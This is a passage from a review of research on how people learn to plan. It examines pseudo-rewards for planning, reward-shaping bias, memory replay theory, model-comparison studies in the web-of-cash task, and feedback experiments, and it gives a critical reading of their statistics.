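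But the agent gives nothing back when it stops. Stopping does not change its beliefs, so the pseudo-reward for stopping is zero, whereas Grześ's condition requires a deduction of $w V(b)$. With a fee of $\lambda$ per click, no discounting and $N$ clicks, the agent's expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[V(b_{\text{stop}})] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[N] + w\big(\mathbb{E}[V(b_{\text{stop}})] - V(b_0)\big)$$

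which equals

$$(1+w)\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(b_{\text{stop}})] - \frac{\lambda}{1+w}\,\mathbb{E}[N]\Big) - w V(b_0)$$

The last term is the same whatever the agent does, and multiplying the rest by $1+w$ does not change which strategy is best. The agent's best strategy is therefore the one that would be right if each click cost only $\lambda/(1+w)$, which is half the actual cost when $w = 1$.

The fork shows the damage when a click costs 8.

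| Strategy | Average value of the final plan | Average number of clicks | Return after fees | Return plus pseudo-rewards, $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Click once | 18 | 1 | **10** | 28 |
| Click again after 24 or −24 | 21 | 1.5 | 9 | **30** |
| Always click twice | 21 | 2 | 5 | 26 |

The best strategy is to click once, because a second click improves the plan by at most 6 on average and costs 8. If a learner also collects pseudo-rewards, it values that improvement at 12, so it clicks again half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. Any pseudo-reward weight above 1/3 has this effect.

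Changing the fee can increase the error or remove it. With $w = 1$, the learner makes unnecessary second clicks at fees between 6 and 12. Between 18 and 36, it pays for a first click when it should not plan at all. At the usual fee of 1, it plans correctly at the fork whatever the weight, because every second click is worth either 6 or nothing.

The effect could appear in one condition of the 2022 experiment by He and colleagues. Each node was worth a gain or loss of 2, 4 or 6, and each click cost 5. A click in such a web can improve a plan by at most (2 + 4 + 6)/6 = 2 on average, so the best strategy is never to click. A learner with a weight above 1.5 would still end up clicking, because its effective fee per click would fall below 2.

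The derivation applies to an agent that has practised enough to find the best strategy for the rewards it receives. People may stop learning long before that, and thinking may take effort in addition to the fee. Participants in Callaway and colleagues' first experiment stopped planning too early far more often than too late. A strong pseudo-reward would eventually produce the opposite pattern, although other causes could easily hide its effect.

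Discounting also discourages over-planning, because it shrinks the final payoff. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a fee of 8 and $w = 1$, the learner at the fork would click again after seeing −24 but not after seeing 24. The fitted models estimate $\gamma$ separately for each participant, so the reduced-fee formula only approximates them.

The derivation also makes it harder to identify a pseudo-reward from behaviour. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* tests another extension, which adjusts the reward for each click to represent some people finding mental effort less unpleasant than others. Someone with a pseudo-reward and someone who minds clicking less would eventually settle on the same strategy, so only how they arrive at it could distinguish them.

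A designer could remove the bias by deducting $wV(b)$ when the agent stops. With $w = 1$, the fork learner would then receive the value of its plan as the plan took shape, and nothing at the end. Its average total would be 10 again for clicking once, and 9 for the longer strategy. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for converting internal rewards into a form that leaves the best policies unchanged. In two small simulated worlds, the method stopped an agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training.

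Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect on learning as using that potential as the initial estimate of every action's value. For a learner of this kind, the corrected pseudo-reward would be equivalent to assuming from the outset that one more operation is worth as much as acting on the current plan. The brain could then start with suitable estimates instead of generating a reward at each step.

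### The same comparison in a theory of memory replay

Neuroscientists have arrived at almost the same formula through work on replay. When a rat rests or pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, often replay paths through the maze by firing in sequences that retrace them. In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that each replayed step updates the animal's estimate of how good an action is, and that the brain prioritises the updates that would most improve the animal's behaviour.

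Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, set out this priority as a product of two terms, need and gain. Need is the number of times the animal expects to visit the place in question, with later visits counting for less. Gain is the improvement in its choice there:

$$\text{Gain} = \sum_a \big[\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big]\, Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)$$

For an animal that always takes the action it currently thinks best, the gain is the value of its new choice minus the value of its old one, both judged by the updated estimates. The pseudo-reward compares plans in the same way. At the fork, learning that the right route holds 48 gives a gain of 48, while learning that the left route is better than expected gives none.

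The gain and the pseudo-reward differ if the animal's choices are partly random. Suppose it goes left half the time, then learns that the left route is worth 48 while the right is still worth 0. If it now goes left 90% of the time, the gain is 0.4 × 48 = 19.2. The pseudo-reward would be zero, because it depends only on which route looks best and not on how reliably the animal takes it.

The pseudo-reward has no term for need, because the spider carries out its plan once, immediately after making it. An animal that expects to pass a fork many times benefits more from the same discovery, so need gives replaying it a higher priority.

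A more important difference is when each quantity is calculated. Gain helps to decide which update to do next, so the brain would have to estimate it before doing the update. Antonov and Dayan acknowledge that the theory does not explain how an animal could estimate gain and need in a psychologically credible way. An agent can calculate the pseudo-reward afterwards from what it already knows. If it learned which features of an operation tend to bring pseudo-rewards, as the Learned Value of Computation model does, it could predict something like gain in advance. This is a possible link between the two theories, but neither depends on it.

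Both have a rule for when to stop. In the replay theory, updates end when their expected benefit falls below a threshold, which represents what is lost by delaying action and has the same role as the fee.

The original replay theory also assumes that the animal knows its environment. Antonov and Dayan illustrate the problem with two slot machines. One is known to pay out 51% of the time, while the other's chance of paying out is unknown but averages 50%. The original gain is higher for replaying the known machine. In their extended version, the gain is higher for the unknown one, because trying it might reveal that it pays out far more often. The pseudo-reward has the same limitation as the original gain, because it measures a plan's expected payoff and leaves out anything the agent might learn by carrying the plan out.

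Antonov and Dayan report that the original theory has explained many patterns of replay in rodents and humans. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found partial support for it in people. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths was stronger when planning was more beneficial. After feedback, when no action was imminent, people replayed the paths they had recently visited less often, which looks more like preserving memories than improving choices. These results do not show that the brain treats the improvement from replay as a reward.

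## Whether people use this reward when they learn to plan

Nobody can observe a pseudo-reward directly, so the evidence that people have one comes from comparing models. Falk Lieder's research group has published four studies that fit learning models to people's clicks in the web-of-cash task. In the first, both learning models had a pseudo-reward, so that study couldn't measure its effect. The other three compared models with and without one, and models with pseudo-rewards fit roughly 50%, 40% and 30% of people best.

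### Learning where to look

In the first study, He and colleagues assigned 174 people to the increasing, decreasing or constant web for 35 rounds. The instructions were minimal, so participants had to learn mostly from experience where the large amounts were. A program used the clicks to estimate which of 79 known strategies each person used in each round. The researchers then simulated the strategies on each web and labelled the five with the highest scores adaptive and five low-scoring ones maladaptive.

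Adaptive strategies became more common on all three webs. The change was clearest on the increasing web, where more people searched the end nodes for the best amount and fewer acted without planning. It was weakest on the constant web, which has no pattern to exploit.

He and colleagues then fitted three models to each person's scores: REINFORCE, the Learned Value of Computation model, and a version of REINFORCE that never changes its weights. For each person and model, a computer searched for the settings, such as the learning rate, that made the model behave most like that person. It tried 400 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose what to try next. For each combination, it simulated the person's 35 rounds 30 times, averaged the scores across the 30 runs, and compared them with the person's own.

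A model with many adjustable settings can match almost any data, so a fair comparison has to penalise them. The first study used the Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted settings and $L$ is the probability of the person's data under the best settings found. A lower score is better. REINFORCE averaged 308, the Learned Value of Computation model 316 and the non-learning model 341. But the two learning models each fitted 71 people best, and the non-learning model fitted the other 32 best. These figures suggest that most people learned how to plan during the experiment. They don't test whether people use the pseudo-reward, because He and colleagues built it into both learning models.

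Twenty-one people were still using a maladaptive strategy in the last round. Eleven of them had played on the increasing web, and nine of those eleven had started with a poor strategy and changed it at most once. He and colleagues concluded that some people fail because they do not explore. They also inferred this from the setting $\tau$, which was much larger for these people. But a larger $\tau$ makes choices more random in their formula, so the record of strategies is better evidence.

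### Learning how much to plan

In the second study, on how much people plan, He and colleagues recruited 208 people and varied the benefit of planning and the fee for a click. In two conditions, the web could contain a hidden loss of 1,000, which a single click could help a person avoid. In the other two, no gain or loss was larger than 6.

| Range of amounts | Fee per click | Average clicks per round | Trend over 35 rounds | Share of people that models with pseudo-rewards describe best |
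|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 to 100 | 5 | 5.58 | rising | 63% |
| −1000 to 100 | 1 | 5.69 | rising | 38% |
| −6 to 6 | 5 | 0.64 | falling | 50% |
| −6 to 6 | 1 | 2.59 | falling | 49% |

People learned to plan more where planning was useful and less where it was not. The fee mattered only when the amounts were small. Participants in those conditions had little money at stake, with an average bonus of 2 cents at the higher fee and 10 cents at the lower one.

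The researchers excluded 15 people who never clicked, which left 193. This is a sensible way to remove inattentive participants, but never clicking is the best strategy when the amounts are small and the fee is 5. The group sizes show that five of the excluded people were in that condition, and they may have planned perfectly from the start.

He and colleagues compared eight models. Each was either REINFORCE or the Learned Value of Computation model, with or without pseudo-rewards, and with or without a separate decision about when to stop. They fitted the models only to the number of clicks in each round, not to which nodes people clicked. The size of a pseudo-reward depends on which node a person opens and what is in it, so this discards most of the information that could reveal one.

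The main statistical tool was random-effects Bayesian model selection, which allows different people to follow different models and estimates how common each model is. For each person, it calculates the probability that each model produced that person's data. *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies* explains that a model's frequency is the average of these probabilities across people, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three people give a frequency of 0.6. The exceedance probability is the probability that a model is more common than every other model in the comparison, according to *VBA*, which describes a software toolbox for such analyses.

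REINFORCE with pseudo-rewards was probably the most common of the eight models, with an exceedance probability of 88%. He and colleagues write that they can be 95% confident in its lead, which the 88% does not support. The model had a frequency of 25.1%, ahead of plain REINFORCE at 18.1%, so the other seven models together described three quarters of the participants.

Researchers can also group models into families that share a feature and compare the families. The four models with pseudo-rewards had a combined frequency of 49.6%, and the four without had 50.4%. The exceedance probabilities were 47% and 53%, respectively.

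This even split could mean that half of the participants used pseudo-rewards, or that the click counts could not distinguish the two kinds of model. In the second case, the probability for each person would be about 0.5, and the frequency would be 50% even if everybody or nobody used pseudo-rewards.

In the abstract, He and colleagues write that people might learn how much to plan through "a policy-gradient mechanism that is guided by metacognitive pseudo-rewards". The policy-gradient part has good support, because REINFORCE models, which adjust the policy directly, described 77% of people best, with an exceedance probability above 99%. The claim about pseudo-rewards relies on the ranking of single models and leaves out the tie between families. The breakdown by condition does not support it either. With large amounts, the frequency of pseudo-reward models was 63% at one fee and 38% at the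 other, and there is no obvious theoretical reason for the fee to have this effect.

### A comparison of 86 models

The third study reanalysed the data from all 382 people in the first two. He and Lieder combined the two learning models with pseudo-rewards, with three rules for a separate stopping decision and with another way of valuing the decision to stop. They added a model of mental habits, in which people tend to repeat planning operations they have often done before, and a model that never learns, making 86 models in total. They fitted the models to every individual click, which is a more informative test than fitting them to scores or click counts.

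The analysis focused on 224 people who showed signs of learning, either by changing strategy at least once in the first experiment or by significantly changing their number of clicks in the second. The other 158 people (41%) could reveal little about what drives learning.

The study appeared first as a preprint and then in conference proceedings as *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning in the context of planning?* (He and Lieder, 2023). For the second version, He and Lieder fitted the models twice and averaged the results, and some of the conclusions changed.

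| Results for the 224 learners | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of all models with pseudo-rewards | 42% | 39% |
| Frequency of all models without | 58% | 61% |
| REINFORCE with pseudo-rewards | 11% | 8% |
| Plain REINFORCE | 8% | 10% |
| People favouring REINFORCE with pseudo-rewards over plain REINFORCE | 104 | 106 |
| People favouring plain REINFORCE | 104 | 118 |

Models without pseudo-rewards were more common in both the preprint and the published version, with an exceedance probability of 99%. The best single model was REINFORCE with pseudo-rewards in the preprint and plain REINFORCE in the published version.

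The last two rows compare the two REINFORCE models directly for each person, using the Bayesian information criterion, which replaces the penalty of $2k$ with $k \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of data points. In the preprint, He and Lieder required a difference of more than 3.2, and 16 people did not meet this threshold. The two models have the same number of settings, so a difference of 3.2 means that one made the person's clicks about five times as probable as the other did.

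That evidence about individuals seems strong, but it depends on the search having found the best settings for both models. He and Lieder allowed 400 search steps per model, then refitted the winning model with a longer search for their graphs because search length affected its performance. Some models may therefore have lost only because they were poorly tuned. The published version reports that plain REINFORCE came first in 95% of 1,000 synthetic data sets. He and Lieder generated all of these from their two fits to the same people, so the figure does not show whether the ranking would hold in a new sample.

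In another test in the preprint, which does not depend on frequencies, He and Lieder simulated both REINFORCE models with their fitted settings and looked at the first click of each round. On the decreasing web, both people and plain REINFORCE increasingly started with the nodes next to the spider, but the version with pseudo-rewards showed no trend. On the increasing web, both models learned to start at the end nodes, as people did.

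Where planning brought little benefit, people ended up clicking even less than the best strategy requires. He and Lieder take this as a sign that planning has some downside for people beyond the fee. A strong pseudo-reward would eventually have the opposite effect and make people plan too much.

He and Lieder concluded that people differ in whether they use pseudo-rewards, because the shares were similar in the two experiments (42% and 37% in the published version), which suggested that the situation did not cause the difference. However, each person took part in only one session, so nobody knows whether the same model would still describe a person best a month later. Noise in the fitting could also produce similar shares in both experiments. Even among the 224 learners, the non-learning model described a quarter best.

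### Discovering an unfamiliar strategy

In the earlier experiments, people might already have known the strategies and only had to learn which one to use. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* therefore used a web whose best strategy was too unusual for anyone to have known already. Exactly one of its three branches began with a gain. At the end of that branch, one node always held 50 and the other −50. A click cost 1 next to the spider, 3 in the middle and 30 at the ends.

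The best strategy is to check the nodes next to the spider until one branch is known to begin with a gain, and then open one of that branch's two end nodes. The spider goes to that node if it holds 50 and to the other if it holds −50. Opening an end node has a high fee, but it guarantees 50 instead of an average of 0. Participants knew the highest and lowest amounts and the score that the best strategy could reach, but not the fees.

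The researchers analysed 349 people, who each played 120 rounds. The share using the best strategy rose from 0.8% in the first round to 28.6% in the last, but most people never found it.

REINFORCE models described 61% of people best, the habit model 39%, and a model that only chooses among ready-made strategies less than 1%. Some people in the habit group were probably misclassified. Twenty-one of its 121 members opened every node early on, which would cost 192 points on the usual twelve-node web, and then quickly adopted the best strategy. Their behaviour hardly changed after that, so a model based on repetition fitted them well. REINFORCE improves gradually and cannot reproduce such a sudden improvement.

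*Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* reanalyzed these data and again added pseudo-rewards to REINFORCE, this time with a weight that could differ between people. It also tested two other mechanisms and every combination of the three, for a total of eight models. The search ran for 60,000 steps, 150 times as many as in the earlier studies.

Models with pseudo-rewards best described an estimated 29.9% of people. The probability that these models were more common than the alternatives (the exceedance probability) was 0%. The people they described best did somewhat better than the others.

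| | Average score per round | Average clicks per round |
|---|---|---|
| People best described with pseudo-rewards | −2.99 | 1.87 |
| People best described without | −4.69 | 1.25 |

The researchers compare the click counts with an optimum of 1.67, but the best strategy averages 2.67 clicks. Finding the right branch takes one click a third of the time and two clicks otherwise, which averages 1.67, and the end node takes one more. The pseudo-reward group is closer to the optimum by either figure.

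The difference in scores is 1.7 points per round, and the standard deviation between rounds is 34. The reported p-values are below 0.001, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They come from a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other. With one score for each of 349 people, the test statistic could not exceed 30,450. The reported statistic is 56 million, so the test must have counted every round as a separate observation, even though rounds played by the same person tend to be alike.

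The researchers had hoped that the added mechanisms would explain why fitted REINFORCE models discover the best strategy more slowly than people do. They simulated each model with the settings that fitted each participant, and none came significantly closer to the human rate of discovery than plain REINFORCE, even with the pseudo-reward, which is meant to speed up learning. With other settings, REINFORCE can find the strategy without a pseudo-reward, so the gap concerns how well the models match people. The jumps in some people's learning may account for part of the gap.

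### Other mechanisms that could explain the same behaviour

The studies tested three other additions to the learning models. The table gives the frequency of models that include each one. A model can include several, so the figures in a column need not add up to 100%.

| Mechanism | Second study | Third study (published version) | Fourth study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-reward | 50% | 39% | 30% |
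| Separate decision to stop | 41% | 25% | not tested |
| Calculated value of stopping | not tested | 39% | 9% |
| Subjective value of effort | not tested | not tested | 35% |

The separate decision to stop, which the researchers call hierarchical meta-control, comes from an earlier comparison with 39 people. Jain and colleagues found that the Learned Value of Computation model matched the average learning curve better than REINFORCE did, but went on planning long after people would have stopped. Earlier research on foraging had suggested that one brain region compares the available options while another decides whether to keep searching. Jain and colleagues therefore divided each step of planning into two decisions. The model first decides whether to stop, with probability

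$$P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(M-\theta)/\tau}}$$

where $M$ is the expected value of the best path found so far and $\theta$ is the value that the person considers good enough. If $M$ equals $\theta$, the model stops half the time. Only if it continues does it choose what to click on. With this change, the model improved on its initial strategy 87% of the time instead of 69%, compared with 97% for people. The later studies offered the same kind of rule to REINFORCE, and most people's behaviour did not support it. REINFORCE may not need the rule, since it can learn when to stop by adjusting the same weights that guide its clicks.

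With termination deliberation, the agent decides whether to stop planning by calculating, each time, what it would expect to earn by acting on its current plan. A plain REINFORCE model instead learns the value of stopping from experience, as it does for any other operation. In the fourth study, the people whom termination deliberation described best clicked only 0.43 times per round and scored −7.79, the worst result of any group. One plausible reason is that beginners who have paid fees and seen few benefits may have negative estimates for clicking while the calculated value of stopping is close to zero, so they stop. The model could also fit these people best merely because they had given up on planning.

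The subjective value of effort, a personal constant that the model adds to the reward for every click, is the closest alternative to the pseudo-reward, because in the long run both can lead to the same strategy. In the fourth study, people best described by the effort models averaged 1.87 clicks per round and a score of −2.97, while those best described by the pseudo-reward models averaged 1.87 clicks and a score of −2.99. Some people belong to both groups, because two of the eight models include both mechanisms. The averages therefore do not show whether people click because useful information is rewarding or because clicking bothers them less.

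The course of learning could still distinguish the two explanations, because the effort term is the same after every click while the pseudo-reward varies. Model fits that account for this difference supported effort slightly more often than the pseudo-reward (35% against 30%).

### How far to trust the comparisons

Model comparison ranks only the models that researchers include. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise researchers to give competing hypotheses a fair test and to look for signs of the modelled process in simple statistics of behaviour. They warn that modelling is rarely informative when such signs are missing. In the planning studies, simple statistics clearly show that people learn, but none of the papers reports a comparable sign of the pseudo-reward.

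Before comparing models on real data, researchers can run a model-recovery test. They simulate participants with one model, fit all the candidates to the simulated data, and check whether the comparison picks the model that generated the data. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies* describes such tests as now common. None of the papers on the four planning studies describes one, so we don't know how often their method would mistake a plain REINFORCE learner for one with pseudo-rewards.

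A recovery test would be especially useful here because the models are large. In the fourth study, fitting a model to each person meant estimating 63 starting weights as well as the learning settings, while a typical participant made about 290 choices in the whole experiment, counting each decision to stop. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings*, a study of how the brain responds to unexpected stimuli, used such a test and found that telling rival models apart required good recordings and enough participants.

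The small number of participants is also a concern. According to *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray’s power analysis for computational model selection*, a commentary on a method for calculating how many participants a model comparison needs, the method's inventor suggested that many published comparisons have too few. The 86 models were compared using data from 224 learners, fewer than three per model. Comparing families of models reduces this problem, which is a reason to give the family results more weight than the ranking of single models.

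The finding that people with pseudo-rewards do better has another weakness. The researchers grouped people by their clicks, which also largely determined their scores. Someone who finds the best strategy through a lucky guess will click more often and score higher from then on. A model that makes clicking more rewarding may then fit that person's clicks better, even if no pseudo-reward was involved.

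Such comparisons can also give unexpected results. In the discovery experiment, the habit group scored −7.7 per round, better than the −9.0 of the group for the best-fitting REINFORCE model, even though the habit model does not learn from reward. But in the abstract of a doctoral dissertation covering the same experiment, He (2025) reports that people best described by metacognitive reinforcement learning outperformed those best described by the habit model. The abstract does not explain the difference, which may come from how each analysis formed its groups.

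The dissertation covers five experiments, the last of which replicated the earlier findings in a more naturalistic planning task. The abstract repeats the result that people in the pseudo-reward group performed better, but it does not mention a test of pseudo-rewards in the two newer experiments. The University of Tübingen has embargoed the full text until September 2027.

Research on subjective planning costs offers a model for stronger tests. *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) estimated how costly each person finds aspects of planning, such as looking far ahead. Felso used simulated participants to check whether the method recovered the right values and could tell rival models apart. A further experiment manipulated people's planning costs, and the method reliably recovered the cost of looking ahead for about 70%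 of them, which shows that the estimate responds to the cost it is meant to measure.

Nobody has changed the pseudo-reward while keeping the external reward the same. The closest evidence is indirect. For example, Srinivas, He and Lieder found in *Learning planning strategies without feedback* that people can improve their planning when they seldom get feedback.

The definition of the pseudo-reward suggests a test that needs no fitted models. Suppose the spider is about to go left at a fork with two hidden amounts, and a click shows that the left route holds 48. The spider goes left and collects it. In another round, the click shows −48 on the left, so the spider goes right, where it can expect 0 on average. A learner without pseudo-rewards has good reason to repeat the first click but not the second, which only cost a fee. A learner with a pseudo-reward of weight 1 learns equally from both,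 because it gets 48 from each click, as a payoff in the first case and as a pseudo-reward in the second. If people become keener to click after bad news that changed their route, as they do after good news that confirmed it, that would be direct evidence for the pseudo-reward. None of the four studies reports this comparison, although researchers could make it using the clicks they have already recorded.

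## Learning to plan with extra feedback and with none

Researchers cannot directly control a person's internal pseudo-rewards, but they can change the other signals that the person learns from. Some experiments add a penalty for poor planning, and others hide the score so that participants have to judge their own plans. If people learn to plan by trial and error, adding a signal should speed up their learning, and removing one should slow it down unless they can supply a substitute.

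### Penalties for planning too little

In *Enhancing metacognitive reinforcement learning using reward structures and feedback*, Krueger, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) asked people to plan series of flights between six cities. The screen showed the gain or loss for every flight, so participants had nothing to uncover and planned entirely in their heads.

A first experiment with 304 people tested how well people learn to plan from payoffs alone. In one condition, people who planned further ahead earned more, and only those who planned the whole route made a profit. In the other, the researchers added the same amount to every flight's payoff in half of the problems and subtracted an amount in the rest. This left the best route unchanged but hid the benefit of planning, because even a perfect plan sometimes lost $10 or more and a careless one sometimes gained $10 or more. With four flights to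 plan, people looked 2.96 steps ahead on average when payoffs were informative and 2.65 when they were confusing.

A second experiment, with 324 people, kept the confusing payoffs and added a timeout after poor planning. A program estimated how many steps ahead each person had planned by working back from the last move and counting how many moves in a row were the best available. If the route had $l$ steps and the estimate was $\hat h$, the person had to wait

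$$7\,\big(2^{\,l-\hat h} - 1\big) \text{ seconds}$$

On a three-step route, someone who seemed to have planned only one step ahead waited 21 seconds, and someone who had planned all three did not wait. The program also told people how far ahead they seemed to have planned. The control group waited 8 seconds after every round, however well they did.

People with this feedback improved during practice, and the control group did not improve significantly. In four final rounds without feedback, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). Even this p-value is too low, because the test looked for a difference in only one direction and treated each person's four rounds as independent observations.

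### A tutor that responds to every click

In the web-of-cash task, where clicks make planning visible, feedback can be more precise. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies* describes a tutor that responds to each planning operation as soon as it happens. A program first solves the metalevel decision problem exactly, then compares the participant's operation with the best one:

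$$\text{loss}(b,c) = \max_{c'} Q^*(b,c') - Q^*(b,c)$$

If the loss is zero, the participant carries on. Otherwise the game freezes for 2 seconds plus a time proportional to the loss, and the tutor highlights the nodes that would have been worth opening or indicates that it was time to move. The researchers set the scale so that moving without any planning led to a 42-second delay. On the increasing web, where the best strategy earns about 40 points per round, this is about one second per point.

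The loss is closely related to reward shaping. Suppose the potential of a belief state is the total reward the best planner would earn from there on, and zero once planning ends. The metalevel reward plus the shaping reward then equals minus the loss on average. The tutor's signal therefore avoids the pseudo-reward's bias towards too much planning. For the unnecessary second click at the fork, after finding 24 with a fee of 8, the pseudo-reward averages 6, while the tutor would count a loss of 2. The tutor also gives credit for steps that only help later, such as the first look at the path with two hidden amounts of 10 or −10. A brain could not easily produce this signal for itself, because that requires already knowing $Q^*$, which would leave nothing to learn.

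Participants practised for ten rounds and then took a test without feedback. Some practised with the tutor, some practised without feedback, and others got feedback on their first move, with a similar delay and a message such as "You should have moved left". The table gives test scores on a scale where 0 is the result of picking a path at random and 100 is the best possible score or close to it. The last column gives the tutor's advantage over no feedback in standard deviations.

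| Test | People recruited | No feedback | Feedback on moves | Feedback on planning steps | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same web as in practice | 151 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 94.4 | 0.59 |
| Five-step flight planning | 297 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 74.6 | 0.44 |
| Five-step flight planning, 24 hours later | 297 | 57.6 | 49.0 | 81.2 | 0.69 |
| Constant web, after practice on it | 179 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 0.61 |
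| Planning a road trip | 1,380 | 43.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 0.18 |

On the original web, people trained by the tutor started with an end node in 97.7% of test rounds, compared with 66.1% for people without feedback. This habit accounted for the whole improvement. Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern when they inferred strategies from the clicks of 164 people in a similar experiment. The near-optimal strategy appeared in 58% of rounds with feedback on planning steps, 31% with no feedback and 24% with feedback on moves.

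Feedback on moves probably failed because it depended on how good the first move was given all the amounts on the web, including those the participant had not seen. Someone who found a 48, stopped clicking and went there had planned perfectly, but could still face a delay if an unopened path was slightly better.

The road trip tested whether the lesson carries over to a different task. Participants typed city names into a search engine to look up hotel prices, under time pressure, and had to end the trip in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in those cities, so planning backwards again made sense. Participants trained by the tutor looked up an airport city first in 46.3% of rounds, compared with 39.4% for those who had practised with no feedback or with feedback on moves. The tutor-trained group did not score significantly better than the group given feedback on moves. Before the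 trip, the researchers had told everyone who practised that the web was a metaphor for life and asked them how its lesson might apply to planning a road trip. They regard the result as an upper limit on what would transfer to everyday life.

In another experiment, people kept using the tutor's planning strategy in an environment where it was not especially effective. They seem to have learned the strategy without learning when to use it.

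### Whether the penalty itself teaches

The tutor both imposes a delay and shows the right answer. A sixth experiment, with 417 people on the original web, separated the two.

| Feedback during practice | Test score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8 |
| Delay only | 77.7 |
| Right answer only | 71.8 |
| Delay and right answer | 87.5 |

Only the combination was significantly better than no feedback. The researchers conclude that both parts matter and that the delay is especially important. But the delay alone raised scores by less than 2 points (p = 0.74), although it gave learners exactly the information needed for trial-and-error learning. Ten rounds may be too few to learn from penalties alone, and a delay shows that a click was poor without revealing a better one. Still, the experiment provides little evidence that people learn to plan mainly from an immediate reward or penalty for each operation.

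### Learning when the score is missing

Srinivas and colleagues withheld feedback on most rounds from one group of players. They recruited 208 people to play on a web where the largest amounts were at the end nodes. The 103 people in the control group played 30 rounds and saw their score after each one. The other 105 played 120 rounds, but after 90 of those rounds a message said that the spider had forgotten to count its money. Nobody knew beforehand which rounds would count. Clicks in this condition cost 25 cents instead of $1, which kept the best strategy the same.

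Both groups improved quickly at first and slowly afterwards. During the fast phase, a scored round raised performance by about 1.5 points and an unscored round by about 1.1, which was not a significant difference. In the slow phase, the people with few scores averaged 32.0 points per round and the control group averaged 30.3, which was also not a significant difference.

The similar final results are weaker evidence than they seem, because both groups saw 30 scores in total and the group that saw scores less often had 90 extra rounds of practice. That group also paid less per click. The best strategy clicks a little more than three times per round, so the lower fee alone is worth about 2.5 points, and Srinivas and colleagues do not report adjusting for it. The fast phase is more convincing, because the group that saw scores less often improved nearly as quickly per round as the control group,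 despite seeing only about three scores in the first 13 rounds.

A plain REINFORCE model cannot explain this, because it learns nothing useful from a round without a score. Srinivas and colleagues therefore gave some models a self-evaluation, which is the value the planner expects from the chosen path when planning stops:

$$R_{\text{self}} = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\pi_b} \mid b\big]$$

Here $b$ is the final belief state. When an external reward $R_{\text{env}}$ is available, the model learns from the weighted mixture $\beta R_{\text{env}} + (1-\beta) R_{\text{self}}$. Otherwise it learns from its self-evaluation $R_{\text{self}}$ alone.

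In the same round, self-evaluation can be high while the pseudo-reward is zero, or the reverse. At the fork, suppose a click reveals 24 on the left and the spider goes left as planned. The pseudo-reward is 0 because the plan did not change, while the self-evaluation is 24. If the click reveals −24 and the spider goes right instead, the pseudo-reward is 24 and the self-evaluation is 0. Self-evaluation measures how good the final plan is, whether or not the clicks changed it. It also replaces the external reward rather than adding to it, so it does not make people plan too much when their beliefs are accurate.

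Models with self-evaluation best described 83% of the people with few scores, compared with 30% of the control group. It is less clear how people used self-evaluation. Among those with few scores, about 35% were best described by a model that mixes self-evaluation with the score, 26% by one that uses self-evaluation only when the score is missing, 22% by one that uses self-evaluation and always ignores the score, and 17% by one without self-evaluation. These shares are not far from the 25% each that uninformative data would produce.

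Models with pseudo-rewards best described 40% of the people who received few scores and 25% of the control group. This difference is in the expected direction, because a pseudo-reward should be most useful when external reward is scarce. But these models probably best described only a minority of each group, and the groups also differed in how many rounds they played. Clicks revealed amounts whether or not a round was scored, so a pseudo-reward could have guided learning in every round, but people seem to have relied more on judging the finished plan.

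In the slow phase, however, people improved only after scored rounds. The self-evaluation model does not predict this, because if a planner's beliefs are accurate, the score and the self-evaluation have the same average, and the score is noisier because it includes amounts the planner did not look at. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that people first gain a quick insight, such as looking at the end nodes, and then refine their planning through slower practice that needs feedback. They could not test this with their models, which assume a single learning mechanism throughout.

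Inaccurate beliefs are another possible explanation. Someone who thinks that hidden amounts average 10 will value an unexamined three-step path at 30, although such paths are worth 0 on average. Without scores, that person will keep thinking they did well in rounds they played without planning. The task also made it easy for people to judge their own plans, because the largest amounts stayed visible once uncovered. Srinivas and colleagues expect feedback to matter more where this is harder.

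### Confidence as a reward

Outside planning, researchers have studied a simpler form of self-evaluation, the feeling of being right. In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) trained 29 women to judge which way a faint striped patch was tilted. The participants received no feedback on whether they were right. They rated their confidence on a sliding scale before each answer.

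With practice, participants could judge fainter patches. The contrast they needed to be right about 80% of the time fell from 8.6% to 7.7%. The improvement was specific to the orientation they had practised and was still detectable ten weeks later.

Their model learns from a confidence prediction error, the difference between a person's current confidence $c$ and a running average $\bar c$ of earlier confidence:

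$$\delta = c - \bar c, \qquad \bar c \leftarrow \bar c + \alpha_c\,\delta$$

If someone's confidence is usually 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an answer given with confidence 0.8 produces an error of +0.3, and one given with confidence 0.3 produces an error of −0.2. A positive error strengthens the connections between visual evidence and answer that were active at the time, and a negative error weakens them. This improves perception only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. It was here, since participants were close to guessing when their confidence was low and did better as it rose.

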